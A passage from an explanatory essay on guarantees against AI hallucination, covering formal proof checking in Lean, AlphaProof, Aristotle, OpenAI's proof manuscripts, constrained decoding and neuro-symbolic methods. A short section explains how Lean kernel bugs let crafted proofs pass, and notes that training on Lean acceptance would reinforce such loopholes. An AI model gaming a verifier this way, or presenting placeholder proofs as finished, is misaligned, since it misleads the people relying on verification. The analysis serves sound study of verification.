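The formula also mismeasures scope (S). A program that prints every possible string in order is very short, so the set of all strings has a low Kolmogorov complexity. A set of 1,000 random ten-letter codes takes about 38,000 bits to describe. A chatbot that accepts any text can therefore have a smaller S than a program that accepts only those 1,000 codes. Floridi expects GPT-4's scope to be very large because people can type almost anything into it, but under his definition that variety doesn't make S large.

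C has a different problem. A single bad input can reduce it to zero. A system that always gets one question in a billion wrong and answers all the others correctly has C = 0, and so does a system that is always wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 4 Carbon almost certainly each get some question reliably wrong, so C would be close to zero for both, although Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. If C is zero, the inequality holds for any scope and so gives no information.

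Floridi's definition requires f to produce an output for every input, so it has no separate category for abstention either. "I don't know" counts as an error unless it is the specified answer. A rule engine that abstains on one question and answers all others correctly would therefore have zero certainty, even though it never states a falsehood.

Critics have mostly attacked the mathematics rather than the idea. In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) finds the intuition compelling but objects to the formalisation. Alberto Messina pointed out errors in an earlier version, which Floridi corrected. According to Floridi, Messina also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon information, which depends on how likely each input is. Floridi agrees that this would be better but has left it for Messina to develop.

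Shannon information would measure breadth better. A system whose users ask 1,000 questions equally often would have an input scope of about 10 bits, and one with a million such questions would have about 20. But the calculator would still violate an inequality with k below 1. If it adds two single digits and all 100 combinations are equally likely, its inputs alone carry 6.6 bits.

The remaining idea is that guarantees become harder to give as a system's scope widens. Floridi supports it with the cost of expressive logics and the difficulty of verifying complex software, which is evidence of a tendency. A guarantee requires a specification, and people can specify correct addition but not a good poem. This explains the tendency more simply than a constant would. The trade-off is also not fixed. Carbon answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 and far fewer incorrectly, which looks like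 an improvement in both coverage and reliability, even allowing for the change of test. Floridi says that, if forced to choose, he would expect his conjecture to survive as an "empirical regularity" and not as a theorem.

### What happens when language models write the rules

If the main obstacle is the work of writing rules, language models might remove it. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's formal language a question about whether the listener had touched something blue in the French capital on a given date. The result looked nearly right at first, but it said that the date touched the object, misused several of Cyc's terms, and left out the listener. They still thought that correcting this draft might take less work than starting from the English sentence. They proposed that Cyc repair such drafts and test each one by checking whether it could already prove or disprove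 the statement.

Drafting statements has since become cheap. The 100 million statements in GPTKB v1.5 cost about a dollar per 7,000, though only about three quarters were correct. At one minute per statement, checking them would take about 830 person-years, over 40% of the time that went into Cyc. This comparison is too favorable to GPTKB, because its statements are mostly facts about single entities, whereas one of Cyc's general rules can settle millions of cases.

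For company policies, the number of draft rules is more manageable. Amazon's system produced fewer than 1,500 for a 274-page document. In the Ryanair case study, several person-hours of corrections nearly doubled the number of correct answers that the system approved. That is very little work compared with the years a hand-built system could take. But even with the corrected rules, the system still failed to approve more than half of the correct answers, although the policy was already written down in detail.

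Language models therefore make premise 5 more plausible where a document already states the rules and someone can check a draft against it. They help much less where no such document exists. For example, a model can draft a definition of a good song in seconds, but nobody has a standard for correcting it.

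## Generating answers and checking them by proof

A program can check a mathematical proof that a language model writes in a formal language, whereas a person has to check the formal rules a model produces from a company policy. The model's errors matter much less when a program does the checking, because the model can propose any number of bad proofs as long as the checker rejects them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and Harmonic's Aristotle use this generate-then-check design. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents it as a remedy for language models that reason well but too unreliably for research.

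### One problem through the loop

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use the school-level problem of showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In a deliberately faulty proof, they factorise the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and then claim that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong, because the product is x³ + x² − x − 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

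A generate-then-check system would handle the problem like this:

1. Someone states the problem in ordinary language.
2. A person or a model translates it into a formal statement.
3. A language model writes a candidate proof of that statement.
4. The proof assistant checks the candidate.
5. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and writes another candidate.
6. The system returns the first proof that passes. If it runs out of time or attempts, it reports that it has no proof.

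In Lean, the formal statement and a three-line proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The top line gives the statement to be proved, for any real number x and an assumption, h, that x is at least −1. The next line states the factorisation and names it e, and the command `ring` proves it by expanding both sides. `rw [e]` replaces the polynomial with its factorised form. The last line uses the fact that a product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Here (x − 1)² is non-negative because it is a square, and x + 1 is non-negative because of h.

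If the model had written the faulty factorisation instead, `ring` would have failed because the two sides expand differently. The error message would point to that line, and the model could try another factorisation.

`ring` and `linarith` are tactics, small programs that each search for proofs of one kind of claim. In Lean, every tactic has to produce a detailed proof in a basic logical language, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. A faulty tactic or a bad choice of tactic by the language model can waste time, but neither can get a false theorem accepted if the kernel works correctly.

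### Why the checker matters more than the generator

Suppose one in 100 of a model's candidate proofs is correct, and its attempts are independent. The model will find a correct proof within 100 attempts about 63% of the time, and within 500 attempts about 99% of the time. If the checker never accepts a bad proof, every proof the system returns is correct. A worse model needs more computation or leaves more problems unsolved, but the proofs that pass are just as reliable.

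A slightly faulty checker changes this. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and ε the share of incorrect candidates that the checker accepts. If it accepts all the correct ones, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

(1 − p)ε / (p + (1 − p)ε).

If 1% of generated proofs are correct (p = 1%) and the checker accepts 0.1% of the wrong ones (ε = 0.1%), about 9% of accepted proofs are wrong. On a harder problem, where p is only 0.01%, about 91% are wrong. The same error rate is therefore tolerable for easy problems but makes the checker nearly useless for hard ones. Language models used as judges are far less accurate than this checker. In Amazon's test on policy documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved about 9% of the answers it should have rejected.

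### What a reader still has to trust

A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, which may not be the one the mathematician intended. Even if the statement is right, the file can add new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, a file that adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then "prove" it in one line. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and a simple command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

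A file can also contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean compiles such a file with a warning, so that mathematicians can sketch a long argument and fill in the details later. Extra axioms and placeholders are both easy to detect, but a system that doesn't check for them could present an unfinished proof as finished.

Bugs in the kernel are harder to detect. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026, either of which could let a malicious program inside a proof file make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), this attack works only if the malicious program runs in the same process as the kernel. It therefore didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be malicious.

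The other bug did affect comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of its discovery. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The file contained no `sorry`, and it passed because it exploited the bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

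An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But according to the Lean (2026) notes on the fix, Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and a separate bug in nanoda, which its developers had recently fixed. Running two checkers therefore helps a great deal against accidental errors, but less against someone trying to fool both.

Flaws outside the kernel can matter too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a nonsensical proof of a few lines that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text.

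These exploits don't suggest that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong, since no mathematician would write one by accident. But if developers reward a generative model whenever Lean accepts its proof, training will reinforce the use of a loophole just as it reinforces a good argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes Lean as "demonstrating its correctness beyond a doubt". Anthropic did take extra precautions with that proof by running it through a second kernel and comparing the theorem with the existing statement in Mathlib, Lean's community library.

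Readers also have to be careful with explanations in ordinary language. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty proof about the polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean, it produced a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Lean has verified the theorem, but the English proof is still wrong. An app that displayed the English proof beside a "verified" label would mislead its users.

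### AlphaProof and Aristotle at the Olympiad

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Proof steps take the place of moves, and a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win.

To give AlphaProof enough problems to practise on, the researchers used a version of the language model Gemini to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations do little harm at this stage, because a statement that differs from its source is still a valid exercise whose proof Lean can check. For a difficult problem, AlphaProof also generates many variants and trains on them while it works on the original, according to Particle News.

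AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) put the combined result at the level of a silver medallist. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

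The systems earned full marks on four problems and none on the other two. This pattern is typical of the design, because a formal checker rejects a flawed proof that could earn a contestant or a chatbot partial credit. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) report in *Aristotle* that Harmonic's system of the same name solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs checked in Lean. Aristotle relies more on informal reasoning than AlphaProof does. One part drafts an argument in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller claims and translates those into Lean. Another part searches for formal proofs of these claims, and a separate solver handles geometry.

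An OpenAI model also solved five of the six that year, without Lean or any other tool. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former Olympiad medallists graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The formal system didn't solve more problems than the unaided language model, but nobody had to read its proofs to know that they were valid.

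This advantage is small for five Olympiad problems but large for research. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, explains in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models make mistakes that no person who understood the words would make, so experienced reviewers may not look for them.

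### What "hallucination-free" covers

Harmonic's label fits best when the user supplies the formal statements. In *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), for example, people gave Aristotle Lean code that stated lemmas (intermediate results) without proving them. Aristotle tried to fill in the proofs and left the rest of the code alone. If Lean's kernel works, any complete proof Aristotle returns under these conditions is correct.

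If a user asks a question in English, the label covers only the Lean proof, because the kernel doesn't check the translation into Lean or back into English.

The label also doesn't describe how often Aristotle will succeed. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a rival system, compares the two systems on formalising two research papers. Aristotle worked on one for over 40 hours and produced 751 lines of Lean, with two `sorry` placeholders for the deepest parts of the paper. It worked on the other for over 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof. LeanMarathon completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines respectively.

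The rival system's developers made this comparison, and they had improved their system after an earlier version stalled on the longer paper with 26 placeholders left. However, Aristotle's reports identified the missing steps, and a user could see from the file exactly what remained unproved. A language model writing the same proofs in English could have covered the gaps with a confident phrase such as "it follows easily that".

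### OpenAI's manuscripts

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that the model formalised every argument in Lean (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Lean's proof check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

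Someone also has to check that the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice-president for science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had instead found existing solutions in papers that Bloom, who runs the list of problems, didn't know about. Lean could not have caught this mistake, because a proof checker can't determine whether anyone has already proved a theorem.

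On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. This time, formal proofs covered only about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI cautioned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

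OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

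These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but that figure reflects only early corrections, not the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the part of the collection without Lean proofs.

Techno-Science and Fakti.bg don't report whether the corrected manuscripts came mainly from that part. A sign error that breaks an argument would normally make the corresponding step fail in Lean, but a manuscript with a valid Lean proof could still contain the error in its English text, because the English argument may differ from the Lean proof.

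In September 2026, OpenAI announced its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI concluded that they do not, and published a paper together with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences.

One is a lemma that bounds the size of a function and its derivatives in terms of the size of another function F and its derivatives. To control m derivatives of the first function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it differ from the paper's.

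Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

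### Computation and unanswered questions

OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Formal checking therefore added about a fifth to the time.

Formalising a proof can take much more work when it builds on a long chain of earlier results. Mathematicians skip obvious steps and cite published theorems, but a formal proof has to include every step or build on results that someone has already formalised. Anthropic reports that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, not counting Mathlib. The project used about 6 billion output tokens. It checked a theorem that mathematicians already accepted, since Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995.

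Unanswered questions are harder to count because companies rarely publish their failures. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In October, OpenAI reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, about 9% of those attempted led to a published result. Lean can't have been the only filter, since more than half of the main results lack a formal proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems as well.

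A 9% success rate may be excellent on open research problems, though it would be unacceptable in a customer-service chatbot. A mathematician loses little when the system reports that it found nothing, and a correct proof is just as valuable after many failed attempts.

### Proofs about software

Programs are the other main subject of machine-checked proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* says engineers have used proof assistants to verify software including cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Even experts find the work slow and prone to error, which has limited it to software whose failure would have very serious consequences. When Galois tried Claude Code, the model completed many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a person to manage the project.

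The largest effort so far comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on many automatically generated inputs.

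Such testing can find a fault only if a test input triggers it, whereas a proof covers every input that its statement allows. A proof about the compiled code also doesn't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly.

A security property is much narrower than correctness, however. A typical one is that a program never writes outside its reserved memory. A user would need to know which properties Claude proved for each of the 123 libraries, and under what assumptions, before relying on the word "verified".

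Two bugs that kirancodes describes show what a proof can leave out. Automated testing of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean, revealed both in April 2026. One was in the archive reader, which accepted the file size stated in an archive without checking it, so an attacker could stop the program with a false size. No proof covered this behaviour because the specification did not include it.

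The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs rely on. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime write past the end of a memory buffer. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime worked correctly, so the bug did not contradict any of them.

### Fields with and without a checker

Generate-then-check needs a precise test for correct answers that is easier to carry out than finding the answer. Mathematics and many questions about software meet both conditions, as do smaller tasks such as checking a sum, a timetable or a delivery plan against stated requirements. Company policies meet them only partly, because a solver can check an answer against the rules but cannot check whether a customer has described her situation accurately.

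No such test exists for most everyday facts. A formal proof about someone's birthday, a historical event or a drug's side effects needs premises about the world, and the kernel cannot test those premises.

In the natural sciences, experiments can check a model's proposals. A laboratory can synthesise a proposed compound and test whether it has the predicted properties. But each test may take weeks, which rules out thousands of attempts, and an experiment can give the wrong result. By the calculation above, if good proposals are rare, even a low false-positive rate would produce far more false positives than true discoveries.

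In some fields, software can check part of an answer. For example, it can confirm that a cited paper or court case exists and reject any answer with an invented reference. But this check would miss most of the errors HalluHard found when models used web search to answer research questions, because the cited paper usually existed but often didn't support the claim. A proof assistant can't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it until someone has translated both from ordinary language into a formal one.

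## Building mathematical structure into the network

A proof checker examines an answer after a model has written it. Engineers can also build formal relations into the model itself, so that it cannot produce certain answers or learns to avoid them. D'Avila Garcez was describing this design when he wrote that such an AI "will never hallucinate". What this design guarantees depends on whether engineers build the relations into the choice of the next word, the network's last layer, the training objective or the architecture.

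### Restricting the form of an answer

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens a language model can choose. Before the model picks each token, a program sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Developers use this method to get output that other software can read, such as a completed form. If the program works correctly and the model finishes writing, the output always follows the grammar.

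Suppose the form asks for a birthday as a day and a month. Pairing the numbers 1 to 31 with the twelve months gives 372 combinations. A grammar can exclude the six that don't exist: 30 and 31 February, and the 31st of April, June, September and November. Once the model has written "31", for example, it can't continue with "February". But for any person, 371 of the 372 combinations are wrong, and the grammar removes only six of them. It would have allowed all three wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday.

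The grammar can make errors harder to notice. A reader can tell that "31 February" is wrong, but if the grammar blocks "February" after "31", the model writes a month such as March and the error looks plausible. A grammar that allows only dates also blocks "I don't know", so a model that would have abstained 60% of the time gives a date every time unless the developers add "unknown" to the permitted answers.

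Blocking tokens one at a time can also favour answers to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose a model starts a date with "31" half the time and "28" the other half, and follows "31" with "February" 90% of the time. Real dates that begin with 31 then have a probability of only 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If the program discarded impossible dates and let the model start again, about 9% of the answers would begin with 31 (0.05/0.55). If it instead blocked "February" after the model had produced "31", 50% of the answers would begin with 31.

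A stricter grammar that allowed only titles from a library catalogue would prevent invented references, but the model could still pick the wrong title. To exclude every wrong birthday, the grammar would have to allow only the right one, and then the model would contribute nothing to the answer.

### Constraint layers

A constraint layer replaces a network's provisional output with one that satisfies stated rules. One method is projection, which uses the closest output the rules allow.

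Suppose a network extracts three figures from a company's report, in millions of dollars: home sales, foreign sales and total sales. The first two must add up to the third. The network outputs 50, 30 and 90, which leaves a gap of 10. Projection spreads the gap evenly and gives 53.3, 33.3 and 86.7.

If the true figures are 50, 40 and 90, only one of the network's original figures was wrong. After projection, the figures add up, but all three are wrong.

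By another measure, the output improved, because the sum of the squared errors fell from 100 to about 67. The layer can never increase this sum if the true figures satisfy the rules and the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It can still make individual figures less accurate. If the company has licensing income that appears only in the total, the true figures break the rule, and the layer will change figures that were right.

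For labels, a layer can enforce a rule by adjusting the probabilities of label combinations. Suppose a network looks at a picture of a toy plane and gives a 60% chance that it shows a bird and, independently, a 50% chance that it shows an animal. Labels sampled from this output would be "bird but not animal" 30% of the time, breaking the rule "every bird is an animal". The layer sets the probability of that combination to zero and rescales the others, so sampled labels never break the rule, for this picture or any other. But the most probable combination is then "bird and animal", at 43%, and both labels are false.

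### Rules in the training objective

Developers can instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes breaking a rule. A common penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability that the output satisfies the rule. In the bird example, q is 70%, so the penalty is about 0.36. As Marra and colleagues noted, such a penalty encourages a network to follow a rule but doesn't enforce it. The penalty is computed only during training, not when a user submits a new picture.

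*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point into a test that an engineer can apply before running a system. An answer inherits the limits of any component that was fitted to data in training, but only if the system uses that component to compute the answer. Logic Tensor Networks, which d'Avila Garcez helped to invent, fail the test because a fitted network still computes the answers. The method ∂ILP passes because it extracts a program during training and then runs that program. Passing doesn't guarantee true answers, because a system can run a wrong rule exactly. The program must also match the process that produced the data.

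### Categorical deep learning

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposes specifying whole architectures by the structure they must preserve. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them and the ways those maps combine. A map preserves structure if applying an operation and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the corresponding operation.

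Shifting a picture is the standard example of such an operation. A designer may require that

f(g ▷ x) = g ▷ f(x),

where x is the picture, f is a layer of the network and g ▷ x is the picture after the shift g. A picture with two pixels is enough to show what this does. A simple layer has four weights:

y₁ = a·x₁ + b·x₂

y₂ = c·x₁ + d·x₂.

If pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other, a shift by one place swaps x₁ and x₂. The first output then becomes a·x₂ + b·x₁, which must equal the old second output, c·x₁ + d·x₂, for every picture, so a = d and b = c. The layer then responds to shifts in the required way whatever values training gives the two remaining weights, even on pictures unlike any in the training data. But the requirement doesn't determine what the network recognises, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" also treats shifted pictures alike.

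Earlier theory handled only operations that someone can undo, such as shifts and rotations. Gavranović and colleagues extend it to others, such as adding an item to a list. A network f that reads lists must satisfy two equations:

f(empty list) = r₀

f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)).

Here h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. If r₀ is 0 and r₁ is addition, f computes the sum of the list. If r₁ is a learned step, f is a recurrent network, which applies the same step to each item in turn. Suppose the trained r₁ always adds 1 too many. For the list 3, 4, 5, the network then returns 15 instead of 12, even though both equations still hold.

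The paper derives shift-respecting layers and recurrent networks from one theory, along with formal conditions for using the same weights in several places. Its case rests on derivations, not experiments. The idea most relevant to hallucination, that networks could learn "verifiably correct logical argument, or code", is only a hypothesis. One suggested step is a network that learns only well-typed functions, which always return the right kind of output. For a function from people to birthdays, this guarantees only that the output is a date, as the birthday grammar did.

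*Rethinking AI* (Mahadevan, 2026) proposes to rebuild machine learning on functors, which map both the objects in a category and the relations between them. One example is clustering, or sorting data points into groups. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no clustering method can meet three natural requirements at once, and later researchers avoided the impossibility by treating clustering as a functor. This is a mathematical gain, but a method that is consistent in this sense can still produce groups that correspond to nothing in the world.

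Two of the 2024 paper's three lead authors worked at Symbolica, a start-up that had raised $33 million by its launch that year. Its chief executive, George Morgan, told VentureBeat that building structure into models would give them a native ability to reason, make them interpretable and reduce the data they need.

Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* describes a "non-LLM categorical architecture" for generating provably correct programs. It also states that the company has not solved general-purpose program synthesis and that "success is not guaranteed". Symbolica's posts from December 2025 to March 2026 are all about Agentica, a framework in which other companies' language models work by writing and running code.

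Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.28% on a set of abstract puzzles, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 350 lines of Python. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified 36.08% on the public version of a harder test, where the same model without Agentica scored 0.2%. These results show how much a language model can benefit from running code, but they don't test a categorical architecture, and neither benchmark counts false statements about the world.

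The change of direction may have had personal causes. Baez (2025) reports in *Category Theorists in AI* that Morgan never fully accepted the categorical approach and fired some of the category theorists he had hired. The account is second-hand, and nondisclosure agreements prevent those who left from discussing it publicly. Neither the 2024 paper nor Symbolica's published results measure any effect of categorical deep learning on factual accuracy.

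### Tensor Logic

*Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) makes a much stronger claim for a programming language that combines rules and neural networks, describing its reasoning as "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature".

The language stores facts in tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. In the family from the Datalog example, the table P has a 1 in row Eiko, column Cho, because Eiko is a parent of Cho. It also has a 1 in row Cho, column Alice. The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent becomes

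G[x, z] = H(Σ P[x, y] · P[y, z]),

where the sum runs over every person y. For Eiko and Alice, the product is 1 × 1 when y is Cho and 0 for everyone else, so the sum is 1. The step function H turns any positive sum into 1, in case there is more than one route. Every Datalog rule can take this form, so the system has Datalog's guarantee that its conclusions follow from its facts and rules.

*Implementing Tensor Logic* (Shah and Zadrozny, 2026) confirmed this on a biblical family tree of 1,972 people. From 1,727 parent–child links, the program derived 33,945 ancestor links in 74 rounds, and a further round added nothing.

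So far, Tensor Logic is a rule engine written in the arithmetic of neural networks. The new part is reasoning with vectors. Each object gets a vector of D numbers, and the system stores facts as sums of vectors or of their products. The dot product of two vectors measures their similarity, and for two random vectors it is close to 0. To test whether an object belongs to a stored set of N objects, the system computes a score that is about 1 for members and 0 for others, with a standard deviation of √(N/D). It classifies the object as a member if the score is above ½.

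With ten objects and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.1, so a wrong "yes" is extremely rare. With 100 objects, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and about 6% of the objects outside the set get a "yes". Premise 2 fails for those answers because no stored fact supports them. Longer vectors reduce the error rate, and Domingos suggests converting intermediate results back into exact 0s and 1s at regular intervals.

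If the system learns its vectors, similar objects get similar vectors and can borrow conclusions from each other. This is reasoning by analogy, which can be useful but isn't deduction. Domingos proposes to control it with a temperature T, by applying the function

σ(x, T) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T))

to each score x. At T = 0, he argues, objects stop borrowing from each other and reasoning becomes "purely deductive".

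The formula as printed doesn't achieve this. Suppose the database contains "Daniel is a parent of Cho", and the vector of a stranger called David has a similarity of 0.8 to Daniel's and 0 to everyone else's. The statement "David is a parent of Cho" then scores 0.8, which the function converts to 0.69 at T = 1, to 0.9997 at T = 0.1 and to 1 as T approaches 0. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the system's confidence in a false statement.

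Subtracting a cut-off of 0.9 from every score would fix this example, because David's result would fall to 0 and Daniel's would stay at 1. But Eiko is also a parent of Cho. If David's vector also has a similarity of 0.3 to Eiko's, and Daniel's and Eiko's vectors have a similarity of 0, David scores 1.1 and Daniel scores 1, so no cut-off accepts Daniel and rejects David.

Deduction is safe if the vectors of different objects have no similarity, and Rocha and colleagues accept that zero-temperature Tensor Logic is exact under this condition. They add that it can do only what Datalog can, and only for a fixed list of objects, because a finished table has no row for a new object. Vectors of D numbers can represent at most D objects with no similarity to each other, so more objects require longer vectors. The condition also removes the similarities that made learned vectors attractive.

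Domingos reports no experiments. Shah and Zadrozny, who received feedback from him, tested learned vectors of 256 numbers on a database of 14,541 entities. They removed 2,000 direct links before training and used half of them as the final test. The system had to predict each missing link by combining two others, and it ranked the right answer first 24% of the time. This is little evidence for or against the zero-temperature claim, because they didn't run the test at zero temperature, and two links can make a third likely without logically implying it.

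The system would give some false answers even with perfect vectors. Entries in a tensor are 0 unless something makes them 1, which amounts to the closed-world assumption. If asked whether Daniel is an ancestor of Finley, the system returns 0, although the stored facts don't settle the question.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network that works with images or text also has to connect its symbols to what they stand for, and it can satisfy every rule while getting this wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) calls it a reasoning shortcut when a network achieves high accuracy on its training data by predicting the wrong concepts. Marra and colleagues' imagined network, which reads every handwritten digit as 0, is an extreme case.

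In the standard example, a network takes two images of digits as input and has the rule of addition built in. During training, it receives the correct sum but not the label of each digit. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

Let r(2) be the digit that the network reads when it sees a 2, and so on. The first two sums force r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The others require r(2) + r(3) = 5 and r(2) + r(4) = 6. If every reading has to be a digit from 0 to 4, three solutions remain:

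| | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shortcut A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shortcut B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three get every training sum right, so accuracy on those sums can't reveal a shortcut. Given 3 + 4, a network with shortcut A adds 2 and 3 instead and answers 5, and an audit trail would show a valid addition.

Networks learn such shortcuts in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a task with the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, which give four equations for five unknown digits. If the network can read each digit as anything from 0 to 9, six solutions fit the equations, and five of them are wrong. Some training methods "very often" settled on one of the wrong solutions.

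More varied data helps. In the four-sum example, adding the sum 2 + 2 = 4 forces r(2) = 2, and the right readings of 3 and 4 follow. Labelling some images of a 2 would have the same effect, provided the network then read other 2s correctly.

The network's architecture also affects how many solutions fit the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts them for training data that contains all 100 pairs of digits. A network that reads both images together can mistake any pair for another with the same sum, such as 3 and 1 for 2 and 2. Two pairs add up to 1, and the network can read each as either, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. Ten pairs add up to 9, which gives 10¹⁰. Multiplying over all the sums gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ solutions, of which only one is intended. If the network instead reads each image separately with the same reader, no shortcuts remain,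 because 3 + 3 = 6 allows only one reading of a 3.

Researchers can count the solutions for digits because they know all the possible readings, but nobody has a full list of readings for a network that extracts "high risk" or "eligible" from documents. Checking a sample of that network's intermediate labels by hand is probably the best available test. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a remedy based on prototypes, or typical examples of each concept.

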